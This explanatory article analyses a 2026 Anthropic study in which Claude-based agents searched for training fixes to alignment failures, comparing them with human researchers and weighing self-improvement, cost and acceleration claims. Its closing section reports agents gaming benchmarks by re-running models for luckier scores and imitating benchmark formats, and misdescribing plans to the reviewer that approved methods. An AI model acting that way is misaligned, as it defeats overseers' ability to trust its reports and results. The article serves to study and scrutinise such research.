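Chen and colleagues propose that in future work, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. The study did not test the last step, but it did test something like the reverse by giving agents human ideas to refine.

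### How original were the agents?

For most failures, the agents found an established technique and kept adjusting it. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues call each failure a "method monoculture" in a chart caption.

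The agents could still change methods when the results favoured it. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they began mainly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better. On privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking, they kept trying different kinds of methods until the end.

The five agents working on each failure shared a literature survey, results and code, so it is hard to tell how much of their convergence is due to Claude. Five human researchers sharing the same material might well have converged too. The convergence also seems to have done little harm to the benchmark scores. Averaged over the ten runs, the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the search, and the long period of refinement added the rest.

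Human proposals were not obviously more original than the agents'. Three Claude models rated methods from 1 to 100 on how far they departed from earlier work and how surprising they were. The agents' winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. A score from 21 to 40 means a close variant or an obvious combination of known techniques. Claude was judging work by Claude, so small differences mean little, but neither group came near the top of the scale.

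The best human idea for deception and the agents' winning method were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, using answers from the model itself. The human researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in. The agent paired true statements with false ones in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct only the false ones.

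Both write-ups cite the same earlier paper on consistency training, but the agent's write-up gives a different title and a later year. The monitors compared each write-up with the code, but their instructions, as Chen and colleagues describe them, didn't require them to check the references.

### Did human direction help?

Begeek reported that human-guided research directions did not improve performance. That matches the result, but the experiment was narrower than the sentence suggests.

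Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with one human-written idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The runs used the same target models and covered the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. In the guided runs, the agents had to implement the human idea faithfully and measure it before changing its core mechanism. They could then refine it, combine it with other techniques, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs ended with about the same results.

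Chen and colleagues write that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help". Both sets of agents had read the same research literature, which supplied plenty of human ideas, and the briefing gave every agent a short hint about what would raise the score on each benchmark. The comparison tests only whether having an experienced researcher choose the starting point helps on a problem with existing literature and a numerical score.

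A further experiment on jailbreaks suggests why the starting point made so little difference. The researchers compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one, and teams whose agents each had a different one, with seven runs of each kind. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the methods were. They sorted them into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy of each group of eleven consecutive methods:

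H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of methods that belong to family i. The result is 0 bits if all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with five different human ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the result when ten out of eleven methods belong to the same family.

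### Two earlier projects in 2026

The August study was at least the third project from the Anthropic Fellows Program that year in which agents worked on alignment, and their jobs differed between projects.

In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It forms hypotheses about what triggers the behaviour and generates harmful requests to test each one, along with similar but harmless requests. It then retrains the model on a mixture of these examples and ordinary training data, adjusting the mixture and the settings after each attempt. The harmless requests are meant to stop the model from becoming overcautious.

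Zhang and colleagues tried this on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks, mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B. The failure rate on a public sycophancy benchmark fell from 68% to 42%, and the score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two capability tests barely changed. The agent was much less effective on Llama-3.1-8B, because it had to fill 85% of the training mixture with ordinary data to stop the model from losing other abilities.

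The March agent had less freedom than the August agents. People had settled on supervised fine-tuning as the main training method, and the agent controlled the data and settings. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on the original sycophancy data from Jerry Wei and colleagues, and the model became *more* sycophantic on the Zhang team's tests. The August agents also built on the Wei team's paper, but they used the target model's own answers and tried many variations. Published techniques evidently don't always work, so the low originality of the August methods doesn't make the agents' work trivial.

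In April, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the more open problem of supervising a strong model with a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

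If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap in 800 hours of combined work over five days, while the two researchers recovered 0.23. The agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a programming task. Anthropic reported at the time that the second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the programming results worse.

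The description of one AI teaching another fits the April study better than the August one, because in April a weak AI was the teacher. The April study also came closer to making a model more capable, since its score measured accuracy rather than safe behaviour. But its aim was to get a strong model to use abilities it largely had already.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether agents do better with direction from researchers. In the April study, the agents did much better when researchers gave each one a different starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Otherwise, they quickly settled on similar ideas.

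Two differences may explain the disagreement. The April directions were deliberately vague, whereas the August ones were complete proposals. Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents specific ideas, which Claude had generated in advance, and the results were much worse. The August agents also had a ready-made survey of the literature, which may have served some of the same purpose as the April directions. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. Still, the August study alone does not show that agents no longer benefit from human direction.

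Jack Clark drew a stronger conclusion about people's role from the April study. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), he wrote that machines able to propose their own research directions would remove the "only meaningful role a human played in this research". In the August study, the agents chose their own directions with no measurable loss, but people still had plenty to do in both studies. Clark left out the work of deciding what counts as success. In April, for example, the researchers put considerable effort into tests that the agents could not easily cheat.

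### Which part of alignment work was automated?

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Forethought, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have an idea of what they are aiming for. Conceptual research is about what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned. He compares direct work to engineering and empirical research to science.

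By these definitions, the August study automated empirical research. The agents looked for training methods that raised alignment scores, which is almost exactly one of Cotton-Barratt's examples. He wrote in November that agents would probably be able to do this "in the not-too-distant future". They had already done it in August for small models and existing benchmarks.

The study also included some direct alignment work, because the retrained models behaved better. But the researchers used those models to find out which methods worked, and weren't trying to produce safer models for the public. The test on an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to direct alignment work.

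People still did the conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as part of that work, although he notes that researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and that it is often the hardest part. In the August study, people had already built the public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues decided which of them measured the right thing.

This is also where mistakes are hardest to notice. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could fail even if the agents sabotage nothing. The results might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, particularly on tasks with no clear test of success. Chen and colleagues cite this argument to support their choice of problem. In the blog version of the study, they write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible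 human" decides whether a fix works, while the preprint refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The preprint's wording is better because people chose the benchmarks and could have made mistakes in doing so.

A faster search could even make a poor choice of benchmark more harmful. Cotton-Barratt points out that researchers may be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, optimising for the best available measurements could give worse results than following the researchers' best guess about how to train a model.

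## Was it a step toward self-improving AI or AGI?

The case for calling the study a step toward self-improving AI depends almost entirely on the result of one experiment, in which a Claude model trained an unfinished version of a slightly more capable Claude model. That experiment came closer to an AI building its own successor, whereas correcting a small model from Microsoft or Alibaba makes little progress toward that.

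### One Claude model trains another

Chen and colleagues tested whether a current model could improve the alignment of a stronger successor. They had a research agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 try this on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy that Anthropic saved partway through training. The checkpoint had already received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives a model before release.

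The agent had to work on ten failures at once. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, or that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or recognise more often that it was in a test. They scored the attempts with Petri instead of public benchmarks, because frontier models already work as agents and could do direct harm if they misbehave.

In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 therefore closed about 90% as much of the gap as the released model did.

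A good argument for the self-improvement reading is that alignment training is one of the stages an AI would have to take over to build its own successor, and in this study an AI achieved most of that stage's measured benefit in two and a half days. The AI was also training a model more capable than itself, as an AI building its successor usually would.

But Sonnet 5 had less freedom than the agents in the main experiment. To keep each attempt cheap and quick, the researchers let it create training data but not propose new training methods. Opus 4.8 was also a successor only in the experiment. By the time the study came out, Anthropic had finished and released it with its own alignment training.

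The two models also differed little in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, Chen and colleagues reported scores of 156 for Sonnet 5 and 158 for Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If one model's score is that uncertain, a test across a two-point gap is weak evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger one.

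A more serious problem is that the agent spent 60 hours trying to raise its Petri score and was then judged by that score. The 65% is the best of more than 50 tries. In the main experiment, by contrast, nobody used the Petri results to choose a method. Chen and colleagues report no result from a test the agent hadn't seen. They also don't suggest that Anthropic had tuned the released model to this audit, so the comparison probably makes Sonnet 5 look better than it should.

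The 65% is also an unusual kind of average. The score seems to be the one that the paper's appendix describes for the joint searches on larger models:

score = (k / 10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

Here k is the number of failures that improved, and each c is the share of the gap closed for one of them. If all ten failures improved and each closed 65% of its gap, the score would be 65%. If only eight improved, each would have to close about 81% of its gap to give the same score. Chen and colleagues don't give the ten separate results for Opus 4.8, so readers can't tell whether its 65% came from smaller gains on all ten failures or larger gains on fewer.

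*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns in its introduction that this finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment", because the researchers corrected and measured only ten failures. It isn't entirely clear which ten, because the main text refers to the ten failures in the study, but the appendix on the set-up gives a different list, which comes from the week-long searches.

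### How efficient was it?

The winning training set had about 2,400 examples, which the agent built from simple templates and public datasets. On its public page, Anthropic calls this "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure" but doesn't explain what it measured. If it compared the number of examples, the production procedure would use about 36 million (2,400 × 15,000), but the figure could equally be about computing time or cost.

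Chen and colleagues make a smaller claim that outsiders can check, comparing the 2,400 examples with the data other developers have reported using.

| Training procedure | Data used | Ratio to 2,400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | About 300,000 preference pairs | 125 |
| Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | Over 1.4 million human comparisons | About 583 |
| Anthropic's production procedure | Not given | 15,000, on an unstated measure |

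The first two ratios lie between 100 and 1,000, so the paper's "two to three orders of magnitude less data" is correct. But Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat came out of broad training programmes that also aimed to make a model generally helpful, while Sonnet 5 worked on ten failures in a model that already had some alignment training. The ratios therefore don't show that Sonnet 5 is hundreds of times better at alignment training than the people at Meta were.

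The count of 2,400 also leaves out the search. In the week-long searches on larger open models, every submission went through 548 adversarial test conversations. If the Opus 4.8 run used the same audit, 50 submissions would have needed more than 27,000 conversations. That may be a small amount of computing by Anthropic's standards, but it is a large part of what finding a small, effective training set requires.

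Small training sets were normal in this study. In the main experiment, the typical method used about 300 examples to correct social bias and about 2,800 to correct hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, the amount of data had almost no relationship to the score. A narrow fault in a model that already has the relevant knowledge may not take much data to correct, whoever designs the correction.

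### What recursive self-improvement would need

In recursive self-improvement, each AI would build a more capable successor without help from people. The study covers only part of this.

| Requirement | What happened in the study |
|---|---|
| AI does the technical work of training | Yes for the small models; for Opus 4.8, the agent supplied only the data |
| The resulting model is more capable | Not a goal; the agents worked on behaviour |
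| The resulting model does the next round | No; no retrained model became a research agent |
| AI chooses the goals and the tests | No; people chose both |

The biggest gap between the study and self-improving AI is the missing next round. Claude itself did not change, although the agents' methods improved over each run, which can look like self-improvement. After 200 attempts, a research agent was the same model that had made the first attempt, with more notes and results to read.

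Self-improvement is a much bigger claim than fast research because its gains would compound. If each model were 10% better at research than the one that built it, the latest model after ten rounds would be about 2.6 times as good as the first (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A single round in which the researcher doesn't change provides no evidence about whether such gains occur, however well the round goes. In September 2026, the AI newsletter Turing Post suggested testing whether the gains make the next round of research more effective.

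The August methods might pass that test in one way. A model that hacks rewards less, or admits more readily what it doesn't know, would probably be a more reliable researcher, so better alignment could improve the next research agent even if its general ability stayed the same. A natural follow-up would have been to use the corrected Opus 4.8 checkpoint as a research agent and compare it with the original, but nobody tried this.

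Begeek called recursive self-improvement the "real subject" in a heading, which goes well beyond the evidence. Calling the study "a step toward" self-improving AI is easier to defend, because a lab that wanted AI to build its successor would need to automate this kind of work, along with much else.

### AGI

The study gives even less support to a claim about AGI. Chen and colleagues never use the term or make an equivalent claim. They come closest in their opening sentence, where they predict that AI agents "will likely become superhuman at various intellectual tasks". This prediction is a reason for doing the study, and none of the experiments test it.

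The experiments could not have tested for AGI, because the agents did only one kind of work. An agent could do that work better than any human and still be poor at most other intellectual work.

Anthropic's public page is more suggestive than the paper. There, the company writes of a future "when Claude becomes better at alignment research than even the best human researchers", presenting this as expected, and says it might then want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. A reader could easily take this as a hint about AGI, but the prediction covers only one field of research.

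### Could alignment fall behind?

Chen and colleagues discuss a future in which AI models keep aligning their successors, which they call "recursive self-alignment". They worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capability, which is almost the opposite of an AI rapidly improving by correcting itself.

Their reason is that feedback can take much longer to get. In the main experiment, each method took only half an hour to train, so agents could try hundreds of ideas. Some more dangerous failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see one reliably. If each method took two days to test, the five agents in a 48-hour run would test five methods instead of 150 or more.

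Capability research has this problem too, but Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get there. That seems right for much of the research. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but it is much harder to find out whether an agent will start to mislead its user on the third day of a project.

They suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, so that the long experiments go to the best candidates. They would also look for short tests that predict the results of long ones. Such tests could be hard to find, because in the August study the deception method with the best benchmark scores did no better in Petri than one from the middle of the leaderboard. They also propose using the failures of earlier generations of models to predict those of the next.

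Speed would be little help if the research were wrong in ways that nobody noticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons to expect such errors when AI does the research. When there is pressure to produce results that pass review, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. AI models may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't evaluate. Models with similar training may share the same blind spots. The Opus 4.8 experiment is open to this last objection. If a Claude model conducted and scored its Petri conversations, as in the main experiment, then Claude wrote the training data, received the training and judged the result.

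### The June essay and its critics

The idea that AI was beginning to build itself was in the news before August. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It is mostly about capability and the pace of development, so it covers much of what the August study left out.

By May, according to the essay, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They also describe a test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four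 to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In that test, as in the August study, people set the goal and the agent searches for a better score. The essay's evidence that Claude can choose what to work on is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark accept that people are still much better at choosing goals.

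They describe three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its own successors. They think the second is where things are probably heading. In that future, people would limit the pace, by what computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the process would be only 5 times as fast, because the other 20% would still take people as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

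The essay also argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, which drew much of the criticism. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that the company wants to slow down. He also sees the increase in AI-written code as a sign of a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The article notes that the essay appeared days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

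The timing is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, but it doesn't show they are wrong. Giansiracusa's point about code is the better objection, because a company can write far more code without developing better models much faster.

Three weeks before the August study, TIME's Harry Booth took up the same dispute in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026), asking whether to believe AI developers who fear that progress will soon "accelerate violently". Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) contributed to the article. CSET's notice of the same title (2026) raises the question of whether researchers and policymakers can keep pace.

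Some of the most useful criticism came from people who take the danger seriously. In a March poll cited in the June essay, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions the estimate but also disputes Anthropic's reassurance about it. The company had said that for overall progress to double, AI would need to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did. The Redwood author guesses that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast. On that view, a true fourfold gain would be much more alarming than Anthropic suggested.

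METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. In its May review of the report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

### Evidence since August

Better evidence came on 17 September, when Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power.

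The first of these produced the headline figure. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), an Associated Press story, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least "collaborates" on about 90% of the work, meaning it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

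IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method behind the 26% in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. Work that Claude "leads" is AL4. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the levels and rated none of the work AL5.

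The figure comes from Claude assessing Claude, using records that Anthropic selected. The rise from almost nothing in six months is probably too large for grading errors to explain, but the exact level is uncertain. Claude's share of the work is also different from its share of the progress, because one decision about what to build can matter more than hundreds of routine tasks.

In November, METR published a more independent check. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main finding, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading,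 AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is easiest to measure and perhaps easiest to improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limitation and describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

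Even so, METR's finding is much stronger evidence for self-improvement than anything in the August study. It concerns capability, and it suggests that current models help Anthropic build better ones sooner, which comes close to meeting Turing Post's test. In June, Giansiracusa said progress might or might not speed up, and it now appears to have sped up. People still choose the direction and supervise the work, so this is not recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

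Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators add that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic also described AI's effect on its research differently to the public and to METR. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that it might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public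 wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

The factor matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to judge how dangerous its models have become. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, about six weeks before the study of the ten failures came out.

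## Did Claude beat human researchers, and at what cost?

Claude's best methods outscored the human researchers' ideas on every failure where Chen and colleagues compared the two. But the human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents could try more than a hundred methods and see a score after each one. The result shows that an automated search can beat a single untested proposal, but not that Claude is the better researcher.

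Like Clubic, the Korean news site WikiTree left this difference out of the opening of its article, 송 (2026), *앤트로픽 클로드, 인간 안전연구자 28명 제치고 시간당 4달러로 성과 냈다*. The headline reports that Claude beat 28 human safety researchers at $4 an hour. The page's summary adds that Claude improved all ten failures, which could suggest that it beat people on all ten, but people submitted ideas for only seven.

### Who the researchers were

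The 28 researchers came through Surge AI, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each chose the failure they felt most confident about and submitted one to three ideas, 30 in all. Nobody submitted an idea for hallucination, privacy violation or concealing uncertainty.

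The human researchers had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training objective, the data sources and a way of generating the data, under the same rules as the agents. They could see the list of benchmarks and some worked examples. AI assistants could help them find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal and could ask for changes or reject it. Chen and colleagues then turned each accepted idea into code, trained the target model three times with different random seeds, and scored it on the agents' benchmarks.

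This was a reasonably careful baseline, and in some ways it favoured the researchers, who picked their own topics and had a reviewer to catch mistakes. But Chen and colleagues doubt that these researchers were the strongest opponents available, because those at leading AI companies may have stronger incentives, more resources and more time to develop an idea.

### The scores

Each score in the table is the share of the safety gap closed. The last column gives the time from the agents' first idea until their best method outscored the best human method.

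| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' best method | Hours to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%, but failed the capability check | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

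The agents took 6.4 hours on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 10.9. A heading in the paper rounds this to "within six hours", which is probably the source of Begeek's "en moins de six heures". The six hours do not refer to the time the researchers had.

Three of the seven times are hard to interpret. On social bias and reward hacking, every human idea scored zero, so the agents only needed an accepted method that scored above zero. On reward hacking, the agents' first idea did so, and the recorded time of 0.0 hours lowers the average. On power seeking, the only human idea failed the capability check, but the researchers still timed the agents against its safety score. On the other four failures, where a human idea passed the check and scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

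An idea that scored zero under the geometric mean may still have helped on most of the benchmarks. An agent could see which benchmark was lowering its score and work on it in the next attempt, but a researcher with one attempt had to get all of them right without feedback.

The hours also understate the agents' effort, because they measure elapsed time for a team of five and exclude the literature survey that came first. In 6.4 hours, the team did 32 hours of combined work, enough to have tested up to 64 methods at half an hour of training each.

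Jailbreaks are the most surprising case. The best human idea, which one researcher proposed without testing, closed only 10% of the gap, yet five agents needed 14.5 hours, or more than 70 hours of combined work, to find an accepted method that beat it. The agents went on to reach 67%, which suggests that their advantage came from being able to keep working rather than from better first ideas.

### One attempt against many

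Chen and colleagues name two biases in the comparison, both favouring the agents. One is that the researchers could not iterate. In the write-up of the best human idea for deception, for example, the researcher describes the training settings as "starting values to tune" and expects the choice of checkpoint to matter more than any of them. The write-up also includes instructions for what to do if the training has too little effect or damages the model's other abilities. The researcher was trying to anticipate problems that an agent could have run into and fixed.

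The other bias comes from picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Suppose that 150 methods are all equally good and each truly closes 50% of the gap. Each measurement is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Most scores will then fall between 40% and 60%, but the highest of 150 will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average:

50 + 2.6 × 5 = 63

A single human idea of the same quality would score 50% on average, so the agents would appear to lead by 13 points even though their ideas were no better.

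The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible, since the agents spent much of most runs testing variations on one technique. Luck of this size can't explain a lead of 79% to 15% on prompt injection or 60% to 0% on social bias, but it could explain a good part of the 14-point lead on deception and sycophancy. Retraining each winning method several times with new random seeds and reporting the average would have removed most of this bias. The researchers did train each human idea three times.

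The comparison also covers only the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. Chen and colleagues report no held-out or Petri scores for the human ideas, so nobody knows whether the agents' lead would carry over to unseen tests.

For these reasons, Chen and colleagues treat the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor", in which people would refine the methods that agents find. Anthropic gives nearly the same reading on its public page, directly after saying that Claude "outscored" the 28 researchers, so journalists could find it without opening the paper. The evidence for the agents' part is good, but the evidence for the people's part is much weaker because starting from human ideas did not raise the agents' scores.

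The April study gives some reason to think the agents would still have won if people had been able to iterate. In that study, according to Anthropic, two of its researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work, and the agents still did far better. But that comparison involved only two people and one problem. A proper test for the August study would give a group of researchers the same GPU, scoring system and 48 hours as the agents.

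### The deception figures

Anthropic uses deception as the example on its public page and gives four figures for it that are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 82% | Gap closed by the agents' best method in the run that the chart shows |
| 85% | Gap closed by the agents' best method, averaged over several runs |
| 20% | Gap closed by the six human proposals, on average |
| "20% better" | Lead of Claude's best method over the best human proposal |

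The two 20s are unrelated. If the best human proposal had closed only 20% of the gap, Claude's best method would have been about four times as good, not 20% better.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the 20% lead, but the chart in the paper suggests that it is a relative difference. The agents' best method closed 82% of the gap, and the chart's highest label for a human deception idea is 68%. That is a lead of 14 percentage points, or about a fifth more of the gap (82 / 68 ≈ 1.21).

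The same chart probably explains the low human average. Only two of the six ideas have labels, 68% and 51%. If the other four scored zero, the average would be

(68 + 51 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 ≈ 19.8%

which matches the published 20%. On this reading, two researchers proposed methods that closed more than half of the gap on their only attempt, and four proposed methods that got no score at all. "Human researchers closed 20%" describes none of them.

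The public page's chart sets 85% against 20%, the least fair comparison of the two groups. The 85% averages the best result from each agent run and leaves out all the failed attempts, while the 20% averages every human proposal, including failures. Comparing best with best gives 82% against 68%, so the agents still win, but by much less. Averaging over several runs doesn't remove the bias from picking the highest score, because each run's figure is already the highest of many.

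The agents' best method was so similar to the best human idea that their lead on this failure probably came more from refinement than from a better idea.

### Four dollars against 150

Chen and colleagues put the cost of a research agent at roughly $4 an hour, "against the $150 per hour we pay our human researchers". The $150 is most likely the rate for the recruited participants, because the sentence comes from the description of the human baseline. Begeek took it as the cost of Anthropic's own researchers.

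By the hour, the agent is 37.5 times cheaper. But five agents worked at once, and they took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea:

5 agents × 6.4 hours × $4 = $128

One researcher who used the full eight hours cost

8 hours × $150 = $1,200

which is about nine times as much. The $128 is only the price of overtaking the best human idea, however. The scores of 82% or 96% came from longer searches, and a full run of 48 hours would cost up to $960 (5 × 48 × $4). On the human side, finding the best idea for a failure meant paying for all the ideas. For deception, that was six ideas, or up to $7,200.

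The $4 pays only for running the agent's language model. It leaves out a good deal:

- GPU time for training. Each agent had an H200, one of Nvidia's high-end AI chips. If renting one cost $4 an hour (an assumed price), this alone would double the $128.
- The monitors, including the Claude models that read the agents' records after each run.
- Evaluation, including the AI models that graded some of the benchmarks.
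- The literature survey.
- People's work in choosing and checking the benchmarks and building the whole system.

The $1,200 also leaves out the second expert's review, any fee to Surge AI, and the work of coding the idea, training a model with it and scoring the result. It pays for a written proposal, whereas the agents delivered a trained model with a score. Leaving out the benchmarks doesn't favour either side, because both needed them.

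The April study gives a more complete price because it includes the cost of training the models. Anthropic reported spending about $18,000 on 800 hours of agents' work, or $22 an hour. At that rate, 32 hours of work would cost $704, about 40% less than one researcher's day. That is a much smaller saving than the factor of 37.5 that the hourly rates suggest. The estimate is rough, because the April agents ran on an older Claude model and worked on a different problem.

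The benchmarks may be the largest expense for anyone who wants to use such agents on a new failure. A full run costs $960, which would pay a researcher for less than seven hours at $150 an hour, and building and checking several good benchmarks could easily take longer.

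## How much did the agents cheat, and did that deserve the headline?

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed in the main experiment, or 2.4%. Most of these attempts were minor, and none produced a result that the study reports. Cheating still belonged in the headline, because an agent that corrects deception in other models has to be honest itself. But the percentage is a poor guide to how serious the problem was.

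### What the agents did

Chen and colleagues sort the 39 attempts into three groups.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Share of the 39 | Share of all 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ran an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 | 67% | 1.6% |
| Built training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% | 0.6% |
| Misdescribed a plan to the reviewer that approves methods | 8 | 21% | 0.5% |

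The counts add up to 44 because some attempts belong to more than one group.

An agent that re-runs a method and keeps only the best score is cheating, though re-running is good practice if the researcher reports the average. The gain is usually small. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the better of two runs will average about 3 points above the method's true score, and the best of five about 6 points. The monitor's instructions forbid picking the best of several runs, but the agents may not have known this, because the rules in their briefing, as Chen and colleagues summarise them, don't mention it.

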